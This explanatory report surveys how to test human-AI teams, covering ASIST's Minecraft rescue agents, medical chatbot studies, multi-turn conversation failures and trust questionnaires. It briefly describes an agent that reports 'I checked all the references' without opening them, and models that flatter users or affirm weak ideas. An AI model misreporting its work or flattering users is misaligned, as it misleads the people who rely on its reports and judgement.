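Drone A makes one error and drone B makes two, but B gets the better weighted score because A's error would leave the medic working beside a gas leak. If the other weights keep the same proportions to each other, B stays ahead as long as the leak's weight is above about 0.29. Testers should set the weights before the trial, based on the harm each error could do, because weights set afterwards could be chosen to make either drone win.

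The direction of an error also matters. A machine will fail to tell the operator something if it wrongly predicts that she already knows it, and will interrupt her needlessly if it wrongly predicts that she doesn't. All of A's 0.5 comes from the first kind of error, while B's 0.2 is split evenly between both kinds.

A score also needs a baseline. A drone with no model of the medic, which assumed that she knew nothing, would be wrong about the crushed leg and the north wing and score 0.3. It would beat drone A, and drone B's more elaborate model improves on it by only 0.1.

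The method has two practical difficulties. The first is that a question can give the operator new information. Asking the medic whether gas is leaking tells her that it might be, so testers should mix in questions about things that haven't happened and avoid reusing a fact with the same person. The second is that the machine's side of the comparison can be hard to obtain. Porter and colleagues recommend that decision-making systems have built-in equipment for recording data about themselves, which could supply the log, but a language model usually keeps no separate list of what its user knows. Testers can ask it for one, but the answer may have little to do with what determines its next message. It is safer to give the operator some facts, withhold others, and see which ones the machine passes on.

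Designers can use a related comparison to choose messages. In a simulation in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022), each software agent compares its own beliefs with its model of each partner's beliefs, then sends the message it expects to narrow the gap most, or nothing if no message would. Because both sets of beliefs are inside the agent, it can close the gap completely and still be wrong about the partner, which is the error the mismatch score measures.

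### Whether ASIST's agents could read players

DARPA's Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) programme tested many of these abilities with people. Six research groups built software agents for rescue missions in the video game Minecraft. The first two studies tested whether the agents could understand the players, and the later ones used agents as advisers.

In the first study, which Huang reports, 57 people played alone. Some had learned both what a victim detector's beeps meant and that one type of victim was worth more points, some had learned only about the points, and some had learned neither. Agents had to infer which training each player had received and predict which type of victim the player would rescue next. Three human observers did the same from video.

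| Task | Human observers | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the player's training (33% by guessing) | 62% | 64%, 75% and 80% |
| Predict the next rescue | 67% | 70%, 76% and 96% |

The comparison favours the agents because they had survey answers and a timestamped log of every action, while the observers watched in real time without replay. Any victim an observer overlooked also counted as a wrong prediction. The developers reported their own agents' accuracy, and only three of the six groups had results on these tasks.

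The second study used a harder task. *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes 64 teams of three whose members had different information. Each player's map hid different parts of the building. Players could leave numbered markers outside rooms, but one player's key swapped the meanings of two numbers. Marker 1 meant "no victim" to two players and "ordinary victim" to the third.

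This recreates the Sally-Anne test from child psychology. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, then Anne moves it to a box. A child who can model Sally's mind predicts that she will look in the basket. In the game, an agent that models the third player well would predict that this player will walk into an empty room after seeing marker 1.

This time the human observers beat all six agents on all four measures: predicting the team's score, inferring which map and which key a player had, and predicting who would enter a marked room. The agents did better than guessing on nearly every measure, and they lagged furthest behind people when a player held a false belief. These results are more convincing than the first study's because the testers used 24 missions that the agents' developers hadn't seen. However, observers and agents still worked from different data, which may explain part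 of the gap.

Freeman and colleagues avoided the problem of probing players by using the map or marker key they had given each player as the answer key. This makes the scoring unambiguous, but the answer key records only what each player received at the start, and the players could talk. If the third player learned from a teammate in the fifth minute that the marker keys differed, the answer key would no longer describe what that player believed.

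### What happened when the agents gave advice

The third study tested whether advice helped. Teams of an engineer, a medic and a transporter played two missions, each with two minutes of planning and 15 of play. *TRIBE* (2026), which predicts team performance from the same recordings, lists eight conditions: six with different agents, one with a human adviser and one with no adviser. *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 3*, by Huang, Freeman and colleagues, describes the aim as issuing or withholding advice to improve a team's state (such as motivation), process (such as synchronisation) and score.

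Teams with a human adviser did not score significantly better than teams without one, which Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023) call surprising in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*. This affects how to interpret all the other results, because the human adviser was the closest thing the study had to a treatment known to work. If people can't help a team by advising it, the task may leave too little room for any adviser to improve scores. The study may also have been too small. Pynadath and colleagues had 13 teams with their own agent, and a comparison between two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences larger than about one standard deviation.

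The agent modelled teamwork but had no knowledge of the task. The teams it advised had the lowest scores of any condition but the highest ratings for collective effort, higher even than teams with a human adviser. These teams had tended to score lower on game skill beforehand, so the agent may not have caused their low scores.

Pynadath and colleagues also looked at what happened after each kind of message. When the agent pointed out that a player was ignoring requests, the problem became less frequent in 12 of 18 trials. They take this as a sign that the message helped, but a fair coin would give 12 or more heads in 18 tosses about 12% of the time. In addition, the agent sent the message only after things had gone badly, when some improvement was likely anyway. When the agent gave a reminder that somebody should help a player with unanswered requests, improvement followed in only two of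 20 trials.

Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, sorted the messages from all six agents by content.

| Type of message | Share of all messages | Correlation with mission score |
|---|---|---|
| Information, such as the location of a victim | 3% | +0.32 |
| Mission status, such as the time left | 7% | +0.25 |
| Encouragement and praise | 30% | −0.24 |

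In one mission, an agent sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes. This plausibly did no good, but the correlations between message types and performance are modest. They are also based on each type's share of a team's messages, so more praise automatically means a smaller share of everything else. The agents also differed in many ways besides how much they praised. Williams and colleagues describe messages as affecting performance, which the data can't establish.

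The wording and timing of an AI adviser's messages may also matter. In *Communication Styles in Human-AI Teams Tasked with Urban Search and Rescue Missions*, Amresh, Cooke and Fouse (2023) first had researchers pose as an AI adviser to 18 teams. Players acted on information ("there is rubble on the right side that hasn't been cleared") more than on commands ("go to the library"). Four teams then played with a real rule-based adviser for four weeks, and seemed to respond more to unsolicited advice than to advice they had to request. Four teams are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that an AI adviser sometimes needs to offer advice before anyone asks for it.

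ASIST's fourth study moved to bomb disposal and made players depend on each other. Some bombs needed tools in three colours, nobody could carry more than two, and using the first tool started a 15-second countdown. Two agents gave advice on teamwork, and players chose from prepared replies. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) analyses 1,095 missions by teams drawn from 276 people. Teams that scored higher rated their own teamwork more highly, but they didn't rate the adviser significantly higher or lower. Players with more gaming skill or more aptitude for teamwork rated the adviser more highly.

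This doesn't necessarily mean the players judged badly, since a team can do poorly for reasons no adviser could affect. But players also answered a survey question about whether the advice had improved the score, and testers shouldn't treat such answers as a measurement of whether it did. There are also fewer independent observations than missions, because one person took part in 131 of them.

Adam Fouse, a researcher on the programme, told ASU News (2024) that the AI's ability to supply the right information at the right time had proved "a bit limited". *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) partly blames the tests. Players could resolve many of ASIST's situations, perhaps even optimally, without theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others know, want and intend. For example, a clock can remind players that three minutes remain,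 and a shared list of everyone's tools would show a player who lacks a green tool which partner has one. The paper recommends tasks in which uneven information and a complex situation force players to reason about another mind. The reversed marker keys nearly meet this description, but the second study used them to test predictions, not advice.

Newer technology hasn't removed the difficulty. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), people played a shared game with an agent that ran on a large language model. Giving the agent a theory-of-mind capability made no significant difference to team performance, although people felt better understood. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the result may not hold for current ones, but it shows why testers have to measure team performance separately from whether people feel understood.

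### Whether people who read partners well get more from AI

Some of the social intelligence in a team belongs to the operator. Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann studied this in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025), using data from 667 people who answered test questions alone or with a chat assistant. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the questions' difficulty together. Each person got one ability estimate for working alone and another for working with AI. Two people who both get 60% right alone might reach 80% and 65% with the same assistant, and the second estimate captures that difference.

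*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reviews the evidence that these are two separate abilities. A model that estimated each ability separately predicted the answers better than a model with a single estimate, by about five times the standard error. Users who gained most on questions the AI could solve alone also tended to gain most on those it couldn't (a correlation of 0.80). This counts against the idea that good users simply copy the AI's answers, because copying would help only on questions the AI can solve.

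In one paper, skill at taking another's perspective predicted how well people did with AI, but not how well they did alone. The paper also says that people who scored zero on this skill gained nothing from access to AI, based on an estimate of −0.07 with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70. If these figures are log-odds, as is usual for this method, the interval runs from less than half the odds of a right answer without AI to about twice those odds, so it can't exclude a sizeable benefit.

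Riedl and Weidmann judged people's perspective-taking from their messages to the AI, so some of the effect could come from how carefully people wrote those messages. A stronger test would measure the skill before people used the AI, as ASIST did by asking players to identify emotions from photographs of eyes. If the finding holds, an AI that passes with socially skilled test operators may fail with less skilled ones, so testers should recruit both.

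### Whether the machine should be a teammate at all

Porter and colleagues' conditions establish when a machine can be called a "teammate", but not whether designers should try to build one. Klein and colleagues themselves doubted that any existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into the Basic Compact that people make with each other.

In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues for powerful tools that people control. People can keep extensive control over highly automated tools. A digital camera, for example, sets focus and exposure by itself while the photographer chooses the picture. He thinks that treating AI as a teammate leads designers to imitate people instead of exploiting what computers do better, and that it blurs who is responsible when something goes wrong.

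A tester who followed Shneiderman would still check whether the machine shows its state, behaves predictably and accepts direction, but wouldn't score the drone's model of the medic. The tester would instead test how quickly the medic can find the gas leak on the display, whether she can predict what a command will do, how easily she can undo it, and whether investigators can reconstruct an accident from the records.

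ASIST gives this position some support, since the messages associated with higher scores mostly contained information that a good display could show. The strongest reply is that a medic with both hands on a wound won't look at a display, and players in Amresh and colleagues' study seemed to respond less when they had to ask. Testers can compare the two approaches by giving some teams an adviser with a model of the operator and others a display with the same information. If the teams with displays do as well in the situations that matter, the model isn't worth building.

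Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that people who use opaque, autonomous systems in medicine and war should think of themselves as handlers, like those who work with dogs. A handler can't inspect the dog's reasoning but knows its strengths and limits, and remains responsible for what it does. Wood accepts that the analogy is imperfect and wants to drop the parts that don't fit. Unlike Shneiderman, he hopes that people will eventually see these systems as collaborators.

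On this view, a tester would certify the trained pair of handler and machine. The tester would measure how well the handler predicts that particular machine, notices when a task is beyond it, and holds it back. Restraint would count as well as success. Wood points out that a targeting system may strike less reliably because its safeguards protect civilians, and that this can make it more trustworthy.

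In 2011 Lisa Lit and colleagues had 18 detection-dog teams search rooms that contained no drugs or explosives. They told the handlers that paper marks in some rooms showed where scent was hidden. Handlers reported at least one alert in 123 of 144 searches, and the alerts clustered at the marks. An operator who expects a threat could likewise lead a machine to confirm it, so testers should keep the right answers from the operator and from anyone she can see. They should also recertify the pair after each major software update, because the update may change the behavior the operator learned to read.

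## Mistaking a chat interface for a collaborator

It takes a dog handler months of joint training to learn what the dog can do, but someone who opens a chat window judges the system within a few messages, mostly by how well it writes. People have been overestimating chat systems on this basis since the 1960s.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program called ELIZA in 1966. It matched keywords with very little sense of context (*Evaluating Quality of Chatbots and Intelligent Conversational Agents*, 2017). In its best-known script, ELIZA played a therapist and might ask a user who mentioned her mother to say more about her family. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can ask about anything without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. ELIZA's users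 assumed the same of its questions, which had no purpose. Weizenbaum later wrote that even brief use of the program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) quote the remark in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, a critique of today's chat interfaces.

### How the mistake happens

In people, the skills of conversation and cooperation usually come together. A colleague who answers questions well probably also remembers last week's meeting, can see that a customer is getting angry, and would say something if you were about to send the wrong file. A chat system can answer just as fluently without doing any of this. The mistake then develops in five steps:

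1. The system replies promptly, on topic and in the first person.
2. The user infers, as she would about a person, that it shares her goal, remembers what she said, pays attention to her situation and will speak up if something is wrong.
3. She stops taking precautions, such as repeating important facts or asking what the answer leaves out.
4. A case comes up that needs an ability the system lacks.
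5. The reply is as fluent as all the others, so she doesn't notice.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot on Monday that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner. On Thursday she starts a new conversation and asks what to take for a sore knee. The chatbot has no record of Monday's conversation and suggests ibuprofen, which increases the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin. She would have told a new pharmacist about the warfarin, but she thought the chatbot still had that information. If she had known that it starts each conversation afresh, she could have prevented the error by mentioning the warfarin again.

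People can make this mistake even when they know their partner is a machine. Ghosh and colleagues cite decades of research in which people applied social norms to interactive systems they knew were artificial.

### What the window suggests and what the system has

The same chat window can belong to very different systems. The table compares typical examples of three kinds.

| What the user may assume | Plain chatbot | Chatbot with memory and tools | Agent that acts and reports |
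|---|---|---|---|
| It shares my goal | It answers the message, and no task continues after the reply | The same, though saved preferences may shape the answer | It pursues the assigned task over many steps, but may miss the purpose behind it |
| It remembers | It has the current conversation, up to a length limit | It also has selected facts from earlier conversations | It has the job's files and notes, often in shortened form |
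| It sees my situation | It has only what the user types or uploads | It can also look things up during a request | It has what its tools return |
| It will speak up | Only within a reply | Within a reply, or at a time the user has scheduled | During the job if its training or instructions lead it to, otherwise in its report |

A chatbot with memory might have warned the woman about ibuprofen, but only if it had saved the mention of warfarin and used it when answering a question about knees. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests how personal agents use evidence from earlier interactions with a user as the state of the conversation changes. On its measure of retention, GPT-5 scored 94% and Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, scored 73.9%. Haiku's failures increasingly came from confusing the sources of information, which a user is less likely to notice than a refusal to answer.

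Agents have more of the abilities that a chat interface suggests, but they can also mislead users in a new way, because the user may see only the agent's report of its work. An agent can generate the sentence "I checked all the references" without having opened them, so the user has to look at the log to find out whether it did.

Current models still produce many of the cues that encourage the mistake. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checks 16 models for undesirable conduct in conversation, including flattery and deliberately human-like speech. Grok 4.7 did best, failing 20.1% of the checks, and GPT-6 Astra came second with 24%. Another language model judged the replies. The failure rates cover more than these two faults, so they don't show how often a model talks like a person.

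### Members of the public with medical chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's knowledge reaches the person using it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case.

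The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each person handled one or two scenarios, and each group gave 600 responses.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
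| Model names one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the best action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

Chatbot users chose the best action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users had named one, for example, a little under half of the control group would have.

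The table also shows where information was lost. The models' average success fell from 95% to 69% when users rather than researchers described the case. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's answer, so the larger loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions that users put in their answers, 38.7% were right, so users did little better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

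Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the transcripts. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information needed for a diagnosis, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models were inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Two users seemed to judge the advice as they would a person's, and one wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

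This fits the mistake described above, since a patient who expects the chatbot to ask questions as a doctor would may wait for them. But Bean and colleagues didn't ask participants what they expected the chatbot to do, so the study can't show how much of the loss came from false expectations. Participants, whose symptoms were imaginary, may also have been less thorough than real patients. That would affect every group, so it doesn't easily explain why the chatbot users did worse than the control group.

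The researchers repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the best action in 57.3%, well above the real users. They also varied too little: in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the best action or none did. Across scenarios, their success at choosing actions was only weakly related to that of real users, and their success at naming conditions was unrelated. A tester who relied on simulated users would have overestimated how well the chatbots helped people and looked for problems in the wrong scenarios.

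The experiment took place in 2024, and current models have more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues say it's unclear whether that knowledge would reach users or only widen the gap. It wouldn't by itself reveal a symptom that the user never mentions.

### How seldom models ask for clarification

A chatbot could make up for an incomplete description by asking questions. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh and colleagues (2023) examined how often models try to build common ground, for example by asking a clarifying question. They took conversations between people, including some in which volunteers gave emotional support, and had models write the next reply at the same points. The models' replies were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain such an attempt.

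Their later paper, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), studied logs of real conversations between people and models. The people were three times as likely as the models to clarify something and 16 times as likely to make a follow-up request. Some of this difference is natural, because the person brings the task and has more reason to follow up. The 2023 comparison is better evidence because the person and the model were in the same position. The 2025 paper also introduced RIFTS, a set of about 1,800 tasks from the logs in which a model has to judge whether to ask the user a question. Most leading models of the time did poorly on it.

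Newer models ask clarifying questions more often, but not always well. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which studies agents on long tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. Claude's single, selective questions led to better results, although other differences between the models may explain this. *LHAW* (2026) gave agents long tasks with information missing. When GPT-5.2 asked questions, it asked unnecessary ones in 38% of trials, while Gemini models asked too little in 31%. Coding agents seem to do better on tests designed to measure clarification. On one measure in *ClarEval* (2026), GPT5-Coder scored 0.943 when the instructions omitted a premise, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.93.

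A user therefore can't treat a lack of clarifying questions as a sign that the system has enough information, since the model may have filled a gap with a guess.

### What happens when the details arrive one by one

Even if the user supplies every detail, the system may not put them together. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces. For example, an arithmetic problem about making snowballs became five messages: the question, the reason for making them, how many are made per hour, how many are needed, and how fast they melt. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

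The researchers tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Average scores in these conversations were 39% lower than when the models got the whole instruction at once. When the models got all the pieces together as a list, they scored 95% as high as they did with the whole instruction, so splitting it had lost little information.

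Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to separate what a model can do from how reliably it does it. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the model's scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, but unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. A single successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence of how the next conversation will go.

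The models often answered before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on their own wrong answers. All of the user's messages were still in their context, but they used them badly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full instruction and 59.1 when the instruction came in separate pieces. Repeating all earlier details at every turn raised the lower score only to 65.3.

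In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation. They argue that the models are capable enough but misread what the user intends, and they report that a method for correcting these misreadings considerably reduces the loss. Users face the same failure under either explanation, but if Liu and colleagues are right, designers may be able to fix it without a better model.

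The 39% doesn't apply directly to real users because the conversations were simulated. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse, because their simulated user always supplied everything the model needed. The people in Bean's study often left some of it out. But a real user may notice a wrong answer and start again, which the simulated user wasn't set up to do.

Later tests still find a decline:

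- *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses follow-up questions from real patients. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 points on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and the older GPT-4o from 58.2 to 50.2.
- In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on the opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up.
- *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds the loss in questions that require combining several facts. Letting the model retrieve documents raised its scores but didn't remove the loss.

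Patients' later questions may be harder than their first ones. The automated judge in *ToolTurns* isn't given the evidence the model gathered for earlier requests, so it may mark down answers that reuse that evidence. All three tests also use different tasks from those Laban and colleagues used, so a smaller drop isn't evidence that newer models have improved.

### The Procter & Gamble experiment

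*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports much more favourable results from a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. There, 791 professionals spent a day in 2024 developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chat assistant based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who didn't know who had used AI rated the proposals.

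| Group | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 |

On average, one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. People working alone without AI usually proposed ideas close to their own specialism, but this tendency largely disappeared among those with AI. AI users also reported more enthusiasm and less anxiety. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI may be more than a passive tool and can take on some of a human teammate's roles.

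The ratings measure the quality of the proposals, not how the assistant worked with people. An engineer with an excellent marketing handbook might also match a pair, but that would not make the handbook a collaborator. Dell'Acqua and colleagues try to separate collaboration from output quality. AI added 0.37 to the score of a person working alone but only about 0.15 to that of a pair. They suggest that the difference, roughly 60% of the solo gain, comes from AI doing what a human teammate would otherwise have done, though they call this estimate indicative. But a handbook would produce the same pattern, because it too would help less if a marketing specialist were already on the team.

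In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, each person or pair produced five ideas and picked one to develop. The journal version reports that pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time and the groups with AI about 37%, where chance would give 20%. One possible reason is that AI tends to affirm ideas that a human colleague would question. Participants may also never have asked the assistant to compare the five ideas, but a good colleague would have objected to a weak choice without being asked. AI still improved the final result because it raised the quality of all five ideas.

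This looks to me like very good tool use. The assistant supplied knowledge and ideas on request, but the results don't show it pursuing the goal or adjusting to its partners on its own. Its users weren't simply fooled, since they were 9.2 percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth.

Unlike Bean's participants, they also knew their field and had an hour's training with the assistant. They could succeed with any good idea, whereas Bean's participants had to find a right answer to a medical scenario. The two studies are therefore compatible, and suggest that a chat assistant's usefulness depends heavily on how well its user can judge its answers.

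### Whether the interface should be a chat at all

Ghosh and colleagues object to the chat interface itself. A search engine shows several sources, but a chatbot usually gives one answer, and the format encourages users to ask another question more than to challenge that answer. They prefer sliders, visual controls, rule editors and structured queries, with natural language as a supplement. Where chat remains, they want it to offer several answers when a question has more than one. In Bean's study, everyone with a headache could have filled in a form that included how suddenly it started, so the answer wouldn't have depended on what the user thought to mention.

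The paper doesn't report an experiment that compares the same model behind a chat window and behind another interface. Many of the harms it lists, such as the water that data centres use or the low pay of people who label training data, would remain if everyone used sliders instead of chat. Ghosh and colleagues recognise that conversation helps some people with disabilities and language learners, and they object only to its dominance.

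The Procter & Gamble experiment makes a convincing case for chat in open-ended work by people who can judge the result. A form works only if its designer knows which questions matter, and nobody could have written one for every product problem the participants brought. Only 38% of those with AI used the prompts the researchers had suggested, and the rest did equally well with their own. The case for using chat to check symptoms is weaker, because doctors already know many of the necessary questions and the patient may not recognise a bad answer.

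### A test for the mistake

Testers can look for this mistake by asking users what the system will notice, remember and do unasked, then checking each answer against what the system does. The questions should describe specific situations, because people who agree that a chatbot "has memory" may mean different things. After using the system normally for a while, each user estimates how many times out of ten it would do what the question describes. The tester then sets up the same situation ten times and counts how often the system does it.

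Here are invented results for a health chatbot that keeps nothing between conversations:

| Question | Users expect, on average | System does it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it remember in a new conversation that you take warfarin? | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | +7 |
| Will it notice that it needs to ask about other medicines before suggesting a painkiller? | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | +4 |
| Will it remind you, unasked, about Friday's blood test? | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | +2 |
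| Will it correct its earlier advice, unasked, when you mention a new symptom? | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | −3 |

A positive gap means users expect too much of the system. If the gap is negative, they may be doing work the system would have done. The tester should also look at individual answers, since an average of seven could mean that 70% of users are sure the chatbot will remember and 30% are sure it won't. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A system that fails all ten could still succeed up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence.

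For an agent, the list should include its reports. The tester can ask the agent whether it would mention a failed step, then make a step fail and read the report.

The tester should also check whether users act on the false belief, by having them start a new conversation about a sore knee and seeing whether they mention the warfarin. To find out whether the chat window causes the belief, the tester can give other users the same system behind a form and compare their expectations. If the designers add a notice that each conversation starts afresh, the notice has worked if new users expect close to zero on the first question and mention their medicines again. The tester has to repeat these tests when the software changes, because an update that adds memory would make the first expectation partly true, and users would then need to know which facts the chatbot saves.

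## Measuring the team, trust and reliance

The tests described so far produce many kinds of numbers, such as takeover times, mismatch scores and gaps between what users expect and what a system does. Testers need a way to choose among them and relate them to the result of the mission. In their 2021 briefing for IDA, Wojton and colleagues sort measures under three headings:

- **Capability** is what the team can do when the test begins.
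- **Interaction** is how its members work together during the test.
- **Performance** is what results from their work.

Testers measure each of these for the human, the machine and the team as a whole. Wojton and colleagues want the human and machine measures to correspond, so a tester who examines the human's attention and judgement should also examine how the machine processes information and makes decisions. Testers who check only the human's attention are likely to miss any similar lapses in how the machine processes information.

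The table fills in the framework for the rescue team in the collapsed building, with examples of what a tester might record.

| | Medic | Drone and robot | Whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Score on a triage test; knowledge of the robot's weight limit | Range at which the drone detects a body through dust; weight the robot can lift | Role clarity; whether all three have the same rule for whom to rescue first |
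| Interaction | Workload; share of the drone's alerts she notices | Share of survivors' positions the drone reports correctly; battery power left for other work | Interventions, transfers of work and shifts of control |
| Performance | Time to start treatment; wrong triage decisions | Survivors found; survivors carried without further injury | Survivors treated in time, with the worst injured first |

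Team members don't need identical knowledge to score well on team capability. The medic doesn't need to know the drone's search pattern, for example, but she will work against the machines if she expects them to fetch the most badly injured survivor first and they fetch the nearest.

### Measures of authority and supervision

Four of the team measures bear directly on who is in charge of what:

- **Role clarity** is how well each member knows its duties and the limits on its actions, and keeps to them. A tester can pause the run, ask the medic who decides which survivor the robot fetches next, and compare her answer with the robot's settings.
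- **Intervention** is how far members step in and change what another member is doing.
- **Workload transfer** is any process that moves tasks from some members to others.
- **Agency shifting** is how and when roles and control change, and how the team adapts to the change.

The amount of work a person hands to a machine can differ from the amount of control she gives up. If the robot starts fetching bandages, the medic has less to do but still makes the decisions. If she lets the drone set the order of rescues, she gives up an important decision and saves only a few seconds. A tester who logs only tasks would miss that loss of control.

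Intervention is hard to score because more isn't always better. Wojton and colleagues cite earlier research in which some intervention improved a team's performance but too much harmed it. Testers therefore have to judge whether each intervention was needed, and count the times when one was needed but didn't happen. Suppose the medic stops the robot 12 times, nine of them for no good reason, and twice fails to stop it when it drags a survivor over broken glass. A log that records only the 12 interventions would not show which stops were unnecessary or that two were missed.

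### Why mission success is not enough

Suppose two rescue teams each get nine of ten survivors to treatment in time, but one medic corrects the drone's order of rescue once and the other corrects it seven times. On a day with 40 survivors, the second medic probably wouldn't have time for all the corrections, and people would start to die because of the drone's bad rankings. Both teams get the same mission score, and only the interaction measures distinguish them. Wojton and colleagues look beyond outcomes mainly because they want to know whether a team is effective in general, not only in the mission that testers observed.

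Measuring transfers of control also has a statistical advantage. If a team fails in one of 20 missions, the tester has only one failure to learn from. If control changes hands 15 times in each mission, the same 20 missions provide 300 transfers. These give less information than 300 independent observations would, because transfers in the same mission share the same people and conditions, but the tester can still learn much more from them than from one failure.

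However, a team can score well on interaction but badly on the mission. In ASIST's third study, the teams that gave the highest ratings for collective effort had the lowest game scores of any condition, so a buyer who relied on that rating would have chosen the machine whose teams did worst. Testers should keep an interaction measure only if it helps predict performance or explain a failure.

### Trust and reliance are different things

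Wojton and colleagues list an operator's trust among the interaction measures and her reliance among the performance measures. They use John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person reach her goals in a situation where she is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is what the operator does with the machine's output or action.

People can rely on a machine they distrust. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) gives the examples of someone who is bored with a task and someone who finds it too strenuous to do alone. People also sometimes trust a machine but don't rely on it. The medic may trust the robot to carry a child safely but carry the child herself because the robot is frightening.

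Testers should ask about trust separately for each task and condition, because one overall answer can hide two errors that cancel out. Suppose the drone finds 95% of survivors in clear air and 55% in thick dust, and half of its searches take place in each. The medic expects it to find 75% in either condition, which is 20 points too low in clear air and 20 points too high in dust. The drone's overall rate is also 75%, so a tester who asked only for her overall estimate would find no error.

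### Questionnaires and their weaknesses

Most trust questionnaires ask about "the system" as a whole. Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published one of the best known in 2000. It has 12 items, five about distrust ("I am wary of the system") and seven about trust. Testers often reverse the distrust scores and average all 12. That average can't distinguish a newcomer who has no reason yet for suspicion or confidence from someone with strong reasons for both.

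IDA's own questionnaire is the Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST. Operators rate nine statements from 1 to 7. Four are about their understanding of the system ("I understand the system's limitations") and five are about its performance ("The system performs consistently"). Separating the two helps a tester decide whether operators need better training or a better machine. But people can be wrong about what they understand. A medic who wrongly believes that the drone sees through dust would still rate herself highly on knowing its limitations.

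People using Kristin Schaefer's 2016 scale for robots answer in percentages instead, such as the percentage of the time the robot will act consistently. These answers are easier to compare with the robot's record than a rating of 5 out of 7, though the scale still has no separate questions for dust and clear air.

The HRI Scale Database (2024), hosted by George Mason University, grades how well researchers constructed such questionnaires. Its checklist includes whether they defined what they meant to measure, tried the initial items on at least ten people per item, and used a statistical method to find which items belong together. One scale earned 77%. A good grade is a reason to choose one questionnaire over another, but it doesn't show whether a medic with a high trust score will act on the drone's next warning.

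### Watching what operators do

A questionnaire after the mission also gives one score for the whole period, and asking more often interrupts the work. The toolbox in *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task* (2023) therefore consists of unobtrusive measures. Criteria for judging them include temporal resolution (how finely a measure tracks changes over time) and diagnosticity (how specifically it reflects trust rather than something else). Diagnosticity is harder to achieve because most behaviour has several possible causes.

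| What the tester records | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|
| Share of the machine's outputs that the operator accepts | She may have reached the same answer by herself |
| Her answer before and after seeing the machine's | Giving a first answer may make her think harder or stick to it |
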